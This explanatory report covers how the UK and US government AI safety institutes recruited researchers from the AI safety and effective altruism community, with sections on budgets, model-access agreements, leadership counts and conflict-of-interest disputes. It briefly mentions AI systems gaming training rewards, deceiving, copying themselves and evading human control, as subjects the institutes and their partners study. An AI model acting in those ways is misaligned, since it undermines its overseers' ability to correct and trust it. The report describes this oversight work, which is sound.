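# Safety-community researchers in the UK and US AI safety institutes

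## The two institutes and the community their researchers came from

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are small government bodies, both founded in 2023, that test advanced AI. At that time, very few civil servants in either country could examine a new AI model and judge what harm it might enable. Most people with that skill worked at AI companies, in a handful of university groups, or at small nonprofits whose staff feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Both governments hired from those nonprofits and from the company teams close to them.

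This report covers whom the institutes hired and what the newcomers' ideas changed in the tests governments run and the research they fund. It also covers how politics affected these people and their work, in Britain after the 2024 election and in the United States after January 2025.

### Names, departments and tasks

The UK body began as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable models at the time). Hogarth gave those numbers in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which also described his unusual position of reporting jointly to the prime minister and the department's secretary of state. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute counted more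 than 100 technical staff.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the agency set it up at President Biden's direction, partly to carry out duties that his executive order on AI had given to Commerce. Both institutes have since changed their names.

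| Country | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Taskforce (Frontier AI Taskforce from September) | 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute (still UK AISI) | February 2025 |
| US | AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

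Carvao (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025, and interprets it as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The name CAISSI can mislead newcomers because writers on AI risk use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system with greater intellectual capacity than any human. Since Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence" as its new term for AI. Agencies have been rewriting their web pages to match, including the NASA explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

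Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged the UK institute's parent department, DSIT, with the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT at the end of November, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

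The two institutes do similar work but list different risks. UK AISI tests models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, and funds outside research. Its stated research areas include cyber misuse, alignment, control (overseeing an AI system that may not share its operators' aims) and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or evade human attempts to control it. The US list is narrower and omits alignment. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. It also lists assessments of foreign systems, including a search for hidden backdoors, and a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

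### Budgets

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the US center is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget (Garance Burke, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News). Official figures broadly support the ratio.

DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the UK institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published in October 2026, converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, which gives almost exactly the AP's figure of one-eighth. With the £66 million that the institute still advertised in mid-2026, the fraction would be closer to one-ninth.

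The American figure is less certain than the AP story suggests. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that Congress attached to its spending bill for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, which says "up to $10,000,000", so the center may have received less. Congress also directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole. Using that larger sum, the gap with the UK budget is only about 1.5 to 1, though much of the money supports general measurement science rather than the testing of frontier models. The $10 million figure has apparently not changed in years. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki and therefore a weak source, gives the same amount for the first budget, in March 2024.

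The gap is likely to widen. On 24 October 2026 the UK Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), without stating over how many years. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the annual budget to £100 million, about thirteen times the American ceiling.

### Access to models by consent

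Neither institute can do its central job unless companies give it access to their models. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already committed to "deep model access" for its researchers, but Parliament has never made that commitment a legal duty. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of power over model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee pointed out that UK AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, and nothing obliges a company to act when the institute's assessment of a model is worse than its own.

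In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By October 2026 the government had introduced no such law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used that power.

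The US center, CAISI, has also relied on agreements with developers, which NIST describes as voluntary. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center test unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their older agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments.

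The MPs said UK AISI also depends on its access to talent. The two dependencies are probably connected, because a company has more reason to hand over an unreleased model if the people receiving it can find something its own staff missed. In 2023, a good share of the people who could do that already knew one another.

### The safety community in 2023

The UK government has used "AI safety" broadly to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, and Rough includes under it everything from biased diagnostic tools to engineered viruses. The safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and funders with a narrower main concern, catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its core technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern model by rewarding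 some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than programming its aims directly. The model can learn to earn the reward without acquiring the aim its developers intended.

Much of the network's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early supporters were best known for giving to global health charities. Some came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so even a small cut in the chance of human extinction might outweigh large benefits today. Many of the arguments about AI itself came from the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for discussing how to reason well.

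These groups overlap heavily, but belonging to one doesn't mean belonging to the others. An engineer who expects dangerous AI within ten years can have reason to work on alignment without any theory about distant generations, and many effective altruists give only to malaria charities.

By 2023 funding, jobs and contracts linked the organizations in this network. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to EA and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had supported the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Researchers moved between companies and nonprofits. Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), while other OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic. ARC's evaluations team,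 ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release to see whether they could replicate and adapt without human help. Staff from all these places argued with one another on LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum.

Within eleven weeks, the Taskforce had drawn on this network, recruiting researchers with experience at Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley center, and signing up ARC Evals as a partner. It had also hired from DeepMind and Microsoft, brought in the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and given advisory board seats to the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and to a practising family doctor. The safety community was one of several sources of people from the start, and it has remained one. In 2025, GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance and trains people for the field, listed UK AISI, Google DeepMind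 and the US Senate among the places where alumni of its programmes had gone.

### Four tests of membership

The safety community has no membership list, so whether an official "comes from" it depends on the test used. Four tests are in common use, and they often give different results.

Employment is the easiest to check, because official biographies record it, but which employers count is a matter of judgement. Jade Leung, who moved from chief technology officer of UK AISI to vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), earlier led the governance team at OpenAI. A company's policy team may or may not count as part of the safety community. Funding is also documented, but most grants go to organisations, and an employee may not know or care who funds their employer. Self-description respects what people think of themselves but misses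 anyone with a reason to keep quiet. People had more such reasons after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, until then EA's most famous donor, was charged with fraud. The test of shared concern depends only on whether a person worries about catastrophe from AI.

Christiano, whom the Commerce Department named head of AI safety at US AISI in April 2024, is as close to a clear case as anyone. His jobs at OpenAI and ARC satisfy the employment test. On funding, Open Philanthropy disclosed in its notice of the 2017 OpenAI grant that he was one of its technical advisers, a closer tie than most grantees have. He has published on LessWrong his own estimates of the probability of an AI takeover, so his concern is on record. Self-description is the least settled of the four tests. The blog he kept in the early 2010s, titled *Rational Altruist*,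 is good evidence of his interests at the time but weak evidence that he would call himself a member of the community a decade later.

Heidy Khlaaf meets some of the tests for belonging to the safety community but not all of them. She led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, while at OpenAI, and in 2023 she led Trail of Bits' work with the Frontier AI Taskforce. Her CV could easily place her in the community. But Trail of Bits is a commercial security consultancy, not a grant-funded nonprofit, and the Taskforce introduced her as a specialist in verifying safety-critical systems, an engineering discipline much older than the debate about alignment. She also openly disagrees with the network about which risks deserve attention. *Mind the Gap*, her 2024 paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that attention to hypothetical AI-built chemical, biological and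 nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of the military uses AI already has. A count of hires by former employer will therefore include some of the community's critics, and it will also miss people who share its outlook but came from elsewhere.

Shared concern, by contrast, is too broad a test of who belongs to the safety community. In April 2026, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, 2026) asked Congress for more money for NIST and its AI center. The signatories included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but also the business software company Workday and a software trade association. Andy Burnham is a clearer example. He is a career politician who has had no job or grant from the safety community and does not describe himself as part of it. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that "humans have to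 remain in control of this technology" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He was expressing the worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Burnham attributed this worry partly to AI companies and other leaders, and partly to the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, who believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. So by late 2026 an official might share the community's central fear because the institute had included it in a briefing.

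## How the UK institute hired safety researchers

Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field. Rajkumar had paused his PhD in April 2023 to advise Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state. The same month, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the announcement was mostly about building British capability and encouraging businesses to adopt safe models. Safety became the main theme over the following months.

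TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a May meeting at which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise the government access to their models. The government did not yet have people who could test them. Hogarth became chair in June, unpaid, while continuing to work as an investor. He had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like" AI, so researchers who shared his worry could expect a sympathetic boss.

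### Staff numbers from 2023 to 2026

Hogarth's headline measure of progress was the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce put the total above 50 years. Five days later Hogarth told a Lords committee that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, from PhD level to professor (the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)). By the end of October the total was 150 years, and Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI.

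In February 2024, Hogarth announced two more research directors (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, and Christopher Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. In May, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* reported Leung's promotion to chief technology officer and plans for a San Francisco office that could recruit American researchers.

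| Date | Combined experience | Technical researchers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 | none |
| September 2023 | over 50 years | 10 | 6 |
| October 2023 | 150 years | not given | 11 |
| February 2024 | 168 years | 23 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 | not given |
| 2026 | not given | over 100 | not given |

Total years of experience is a rough measure, because one professor can add as much as several recent graduates and Hogarth's reports do not define experience "at the frontier". The headcounts are more useful. Based on them, most of the growth appears to have come after the progress reports stopped naming individual recruits, so the well-documented hires of 2023 and early 2024 are probably a small part of the later staff.

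The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave the latest figure, roughly 100 employees in total, but the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff.

### How the government recruited them

Pay was the obvious obstacle to hiring. Hogarth told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much in the private sector. The institute has narrowed the gap by adding a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025), an advert for a post on its alignment team, lists a top package of £145,000, with a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The post sat outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because it required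 deep expertise in frontier AI safety. A year after the advert, The New York Times reported the same ceiling for everyone below the senior leaders. The first recruits may have had different terms.

In its advert, the institute also invited applicants of any nationality, subject to a criminal record check and basic security clearance, although it strongly preferred people eligible for a higher level of vetting. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team (staff who attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses), came to the institute after studying at Harvard.

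Formally, the institute hires on merit through open competition, as civil service rules require. In the 2025 advert, it also told the future manager to seek out "specific people we want" and get them excited about the job. The two practices can coexist, since these candidates still have to pass the interviews. But seeking people out favours those whom existing staff already know, and in a field as small as alignment that advantage could be considerable.

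Some researchers joined without giving up their old jobs. Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's first research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and Summerfield still leads his Oxford laboratory. David Krueger, who ran a deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described his role as consultative. He returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months.

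A secondment is a similar arrangement, in which an organisation lends a member of staff for a period. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined the institute on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops new ways of governing technology. Arrangements like these let the government bring in expertise quickly, but it loses that expertise just as quickly. In May 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to open secondment routes between their institutes.

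The advisory board included people who were unlikely to become civil servants. Paul Christiano was running ARC in California, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was a professor in Montreal. Both could advise the Taskforce without managing its staff or leaving their posts. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had more direct influence because he was also one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

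The Taskforce also gained whole teams through partnerships. In its first report, it announced work with ARC Evals on risks "just beyond the frontier", which Redwood Research and RAND, a policy research organisation, would help take forward. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety were to connect the Taskforce with other scientists. In October, the Taskforce gave new contracts to Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI to research how AI could increase human abilities in specialised fields, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). At the end of the month, it added Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for sharing access to data and models.

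Four of those eleven partners (ARC Evals, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo) were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. The others included specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as commercial AI firms. But the four were prominent in the work on loss of control, where few other organisations had any experience. A later section describes what became of their ideas in the government's tests.

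Recruitment through the community's own forums was much less formal. On the day the government announced his appointment, Hogarth used Twitter to invite any "AI specialist or safety researcher" who wanted to build up the state's expertise to get in touch. The LessWrong user ojorgensen (2023) reposted the appeal there the same day in *UK Foundation Model Task Force*. One reader hoped that "some LessWrongers with suitable credentials" would sign up. Another thought the government was already interested in existential risk, and wondered whether its actions would help or hurt. The appeal also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, and the poster said they had no affiliation with Hogarth or the Taskforce. A later post there, *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, advertised more than 20 vacancies.

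These posts show that community members spread the news. They are poor evidence that the government decided to recruit from the forums, because the people who posted were acting on their own. BusinessCloud reported in September 2023 that hundreds of people had applied for technical jobs, but did not say how the applicants had heard about them.

Hogarth's account is stronger evidence of informal help. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join" without his knowledge. He said others had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce's work.

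### Why researchers accepted

"We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in October 2023. The appeal to mission seems to have worked on at least one very senior researcher, Geoffrey Irving, who started in April 2024. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring, in July 2023, a potential recruit told them they might find some good people but doubted they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

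Irving gives two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. First, he thought technical progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI. In his view, every existing safety method still had to pass important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, so society needed more time, and governments could help coordinate a slower or safer course. Second, he thought he could do more good at the institute than in a company's safety team. He believed all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior researchers. He consulted many people about the decision, and all but one favoured the institute.

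A third, more personal reason was Irving's unease about doing safety research inside an AI company. Such research can also speed up AI as a whole, for example by making a model more useful and so easier to sell. Irving believed the benefits outweighed this danger in many cases, but he found the argument uncomfortable "to live in day to day" and was relieved to move to government.

The essay is a recruitment piece on the institute's website and ends by inviting readers to apply, so Irving had no reason to dwell on the drawbacks. But his reasons are specific, and the admission about his earlier work is not especially flattering to him. His reasons are recognisably those of the safety community, and none depends on effective altruism or longtermism.

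Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*, because she wanted a body that represents the public to decide how to govern AI. Davies preferred the institute to a technology job in San Francisco. Others told The New York Times that their time there was a government "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. All of these accounts come from people who accepted the offer, so they leave out the reasons of those who declined, presumably a larger group.

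### Officials, academics and specialists in social harm

The first director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office, run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and managed teams working on Brexit. Hogarth credited him with leading the civil servants whom the Taskforce needed to get anything done. Ilott was still director when he and Leung looked back on the institute's beginnings in *Our First Year*. In May 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ.

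The advisory board also had more security officials than alignment researchers. Three of its first seven members were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Their presence suggests that the institute's interest in cyberattacks and biological weapons did not come only from the safety community. A later section returns to this question.

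Specialists in social harm had a weaker position. Rumman Chowdhury joined in October 2023 to work on evaluations of AI's effects on society. She had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and then co-founded Humane Intelligence, which organised a large public exercise in attacking generative AI models. By February she was no longer a research director, and Hogarth said the institute would find other ways to work with her, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. The institute continued its work on societal impacts under Summerfield and listed the subject among its four areas of testing. Siddarth and Huang had meanwhile joined to develop social evaluations of frontier models.

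Some peers still thought the range of expertise was too narrow. In September 2023 Baroness Harding told Hogarth that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline" taskforce, and asked how AI researchers alone could design guardrails. Hogarth answered that he was connecting AI experts with national security officials for the first time, and that a start-up that tries to do everything at once does nothing. He conceded there was "a long way to go". His answer explains why security came first, but it addresses Harding's point less well, since someone who understands both models and weapons may still know little about discrimination or employment.

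### The safety community's share of senior posts

The rough count below is based on public biographies. A tie to the safety community counts as documented if the person had worked on a company's alignment team, worked for a nonprofit mainly concerned with catastrophic AI risk, or received research money from funders linked to effective altruism. Weaker links count as borderline.

| Group | Posts | Documented tie | Borderline |
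|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board, September 2023 | 7 | 1 (Christiano) | 1 (Bengio) |
| Leadership, May 2024 | 6 | 1 (Irving) | 2 (Hogarth, Leung) |
| Leadership, November 2026 | 6 | 0 | 2 (Hogarth, Leung) |

Bengio is a borderline case because his institute, Mila, had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Leung's governance team at OpenAI was close to the alignment teams but separate from them. Hogarth's official register of interests records no job in the community, but he had invested in Anthropic and written publicly about extreme risks. The other leaders in May 2024 were Ilott, Gal and Summerfield. By November 2026 Irving had left, and the institute listed as its leaders Hogarth, Leung, Summerfield, Henry de Zoete, Nate Burnikell and Pawan Mudigonda, a former DeepMind research scientist who had worked on AlphaEvolve.

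People with ties to the safety community therefore made up between one-sixth and one-half of the May 2024 leadership. Including Krueger and Chowdhury, who had already left, the range is two to four people out of eight, or a quarter to a half. People with such ties probably held a substantial minority of the early senior posts, perhaps a third, and a smaller share by late 2026.

This estimate is fragile because, with only six posts, reclassifying one person moves the share by 17 percentage points. Official biographies are short and may omit relevant connections. The count also leaves out the people who ran most of the tests. The Taskforce did not name its early recruits from Redwood and similar organisations or give their number, so the share among junior technical staff could be much higher or lower. Finally, the count treats every post equally, although an alignment researcher who sets the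 research programme may matter more than several advisers who attend an occasional meeting.

### Press criticism and conflicts of interest

The sharpest criticism of the appointments came just before the Bletchley summit, when The Citizens, a nonprofit that investigates technology and democracy, published *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). Byline Times published a version as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Both accused the Taskforce of being too close to large technology companies and to effective altruism, and argued that these influences favoured a focus on distant catastrophes over present harms.

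The evidence was strongest on money and connections. The Citizens listed five grants to Krueger from EA-linked funders, totalling about $2.34 million, including $1 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" roughly this sum, which claims more than the list shows, since research grants ordinarily pay for students and equipment. Krueger had also helped Mila obtain its $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant.

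Christiano's double role was the more pressing problem, because he sat on the advisory board while ARC's evaluations team, ARC Evals, worked with the Taskforce as a partner. One of ARC's advisers was Holden Karnofsky, who had been executive director of Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Given these connections, an outsider would want to know who decided on the partnership and whether Christiano took part, but the Taskforce's progress reports do not explain this. The connections do not show that ARC Evals was a bad choice, and few other groups had tested frontier models for the same abilities.

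Some of the criticism was about ordinary business interests. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose backers included DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Three years later he took a job at Anthropic. He then resigned as chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency after an MP raised a concern about a conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

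The department did not answer Byline Times' questions. It had said publicly that every appointment followed DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and that the standard rules on later employment would apply after each person's term. It had given more detail about Hogarth, whose investments raised the clearest conflict. Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told the Lords committee in a letter that she and Hogarth had reviewed his holdings and signed a statement of the measures they would take (Munby, 2023). She declined to publish the statement, calling it commercially sensitive.

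DSIT later published the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth sold his stakes in Anthropic, Lakera and Conjecture, and arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He sold the stakes at their June 2023 prices, from when he became chair, so he could not profit from later events. He also had to withdraw from procurement decisions about companies in which he held an interest, and could not pass confidential information to outside businesses. He sold his shares in Faculty too, although the department had not considered them a direct conflict. That sale was sensible, as Faculty became a Taskforce contractor in October 2023.

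The rules cost Hogarth a lot of money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was possibly heading for $900 billion. He told The New York Times that selling was "expensive" but the right choice.

The House of Lords committee's report found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. But it objected to the secrecy, and recommended that the government publish the types of safeguard it uses for senior AI appointments and confirm within six months that they were complete.

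Critics also objected to a shared outlook, which selling shares does not change. A researcher with no financial interest in any AI company can still favour the methods and organisations that friends and former colleagues favour. The committee's recommendations on "groupthink" are more relevant to that problem. They include regular outside criticism of policy, formal exercises in which officials attack their own assumptions, and consultation on proposed technical standards. The committee was chiefly worried about capture by industry, but the same checks would work on a network of nonprofits. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, was unhappy with the government's response and wrote to Donelan that ministers had done too little to guard against regulatory capture in important public bodies, Computer Weekly reported.

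## How the US institute hired safety researchers, and the dispute over Paul Christiano

On 16 April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five people to the leadership of US AISI. They joined a director and a chief technology officer she had chosen in February. Four of the seven already worked for the federal government and two came from universities. Only Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, came from alignment research.

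### The leadership team of 2024

The backgrounds below come from the April announcement and, for Kelly and Tabassi, from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

| Person | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Lawyer and White House economic adviser who worked on Biden's AI order |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST scientist who led its AI Risk Management Framework |
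| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI, founder of ARC |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Anthropologist, former manager of defence and intelligence research, head of a university AI division |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer and senior manager at another Commerce agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford political scientist who writes on technology and ethics |
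| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |

By the same rough test used for the UK leaders, one US leader in seven had a documented tie to the safety community, and the other six biographies show not even a borderline tie. Among UK leaders in May 2024, the share was between one-sixth and one-half. Part of the gap is probably explained by the fact that Hogarth had to build a research team almost from scratch, while Raimondo put her institute inside an agency that already had its own AI scientists and a well-known framework for managing AI risks.

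Christiano's best-known technical work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped to pioneer at OpenAI. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. At ARC he turned to theory and launched the testing project ARC Evals, which later became a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). He had advised the UK Taskforce as a board member.

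NIST gave Christiano narrower duties than his title suggests. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern", and to contribute guidance on testing and on reducing the risks the tests found. The job description does not mention alignment research. The institute seems to have hired him mainly for his experience with evaluations.

Christiano's duties also overlapped with those of Tabassi, whom Commerce had put in charge of the institute's main technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models. Neither announcement specifies who reported to whom, but Tabassi, a NIST scientist, held the senior technical title, so Christiano was unlikely to be setting the institute's methods alone.

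### The reported staff revolt

In March 2024, before Commerce had announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

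The story relied on "at least two" anonymous people with direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat did not specify whether they worked at NIST or how many scientists had threatened to leave. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had no replies when it published.

Readers who argued about the story online noticed these gaps. Some inferred that the sources were outsiders, since VentureBeat would have said so if they worked at NIST. Another replied that an employee afraid of exposure might want this vagueness. The missing number seems more important. The headline called it a revolt, but VentureBeat's wording could describe two unhappy scientists as easily as fifty.

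Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month, which confirms that VentureBeat's sources knew something. There appears to be no public record of anyone resigning over it. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was "very pleased" to welcome the new leaders, but this is weak evidence of how her scientists felt, because agency heads rarely criticise a cabinet secretary's choices in a press release. Some people at NIST probably objected, but it is unknown how many did or how seriously they considered leaving.

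Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert VentureBeat quoted by name, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for work that Biden's order had given to NIST, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also thought people should celebrate a quick hire, given the order's tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, and hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment would drive out the best of them.

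The complaint about Christiano's beliefs deserves an answer regardless of how many people made it. It has two premises: that ties to effective altruism imply a prior commitment to a particular view of AI risk, and that a person with such a commitment threatens neutral measurement.

### What Christiano's EA ties reveal about his views

The ties are easy to document. Besides writing his early blog and advising Open Philanthropy, Christiano was one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him alongside Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a parent organisation for several EA projects.

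But ties like these are a poor guide to what someone believes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, so by the objectors' reasoning its fellows should share effective altruism's outlook. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a person close to Horizon said that the fellows' opinions of effective altruism varied widely and that some were sceptical. That person was anonymous and may have wanted to help Horizon. However, the newspaper also found that several fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, which readers can check for themselves.

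Christiano had discussed the risk from AI in public, so nobody needed to guess his beliefs from his associates. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" who had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. The objectors' premise fails as a general rule, but they were right that Christiano expected serious danger.

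It is less clear whether that amounts to a commitment. Being committed to a conclusion means defending it whatever the evidence, and a person who puts the chance of disaster at 50% can still revise that estimate substantially in either direction. Christiano's estimate was very high by the standards of most officials, but it does not show that he would ignore a test result that suggested a lower risk.

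### Whether strong beliefs bias a measurement

NIST's scientists had good reason to be protective of their methods. One of the agency's core skills is "rigorous traceability", connecting a result to an agreed reference standard through a documented chain of comparisons. For example, the owner of a laboratory scale can check it against a weight that someone else has checked against a more accurate one, and so on up to the national standard.

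No similar reference standard existed for dangerous capabilities in AI, such as how much a chatbot helps a person who wants to make a pathogen. Whoever designed the test had to choose the tasks, how hard to push the model, and what score should cause alarm. Even a scrupulously honest designer's beliefs about risk could influence all of these choices. Kaushik described the work as "uncharted territory" for NIST.

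Beliefs can also influence which subjects get tested. In December 2023, during a related dispute over RAND, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence warned that "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language" could define AI governance through decisions about what is most important to measure. This is a stronger objection than the one about Christiano's personal objectivity, because even a perfectly accurate test for biological risk uses staff and money that could have gone to testing hiring software for discrimination.

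Christiano did not choose weapons risks as the institute's subject. Biden's executive order had required NIST to work on them months before Christiano arrived, and Commerce then assigned him national security evaluations. This is a good defence of Christiano, but it is less reassuring about the institute as a whole. Senior RAND staff, who were among the people whose outlook worried the critics, had contributed extensively to the order and so had already helped to set the subject.

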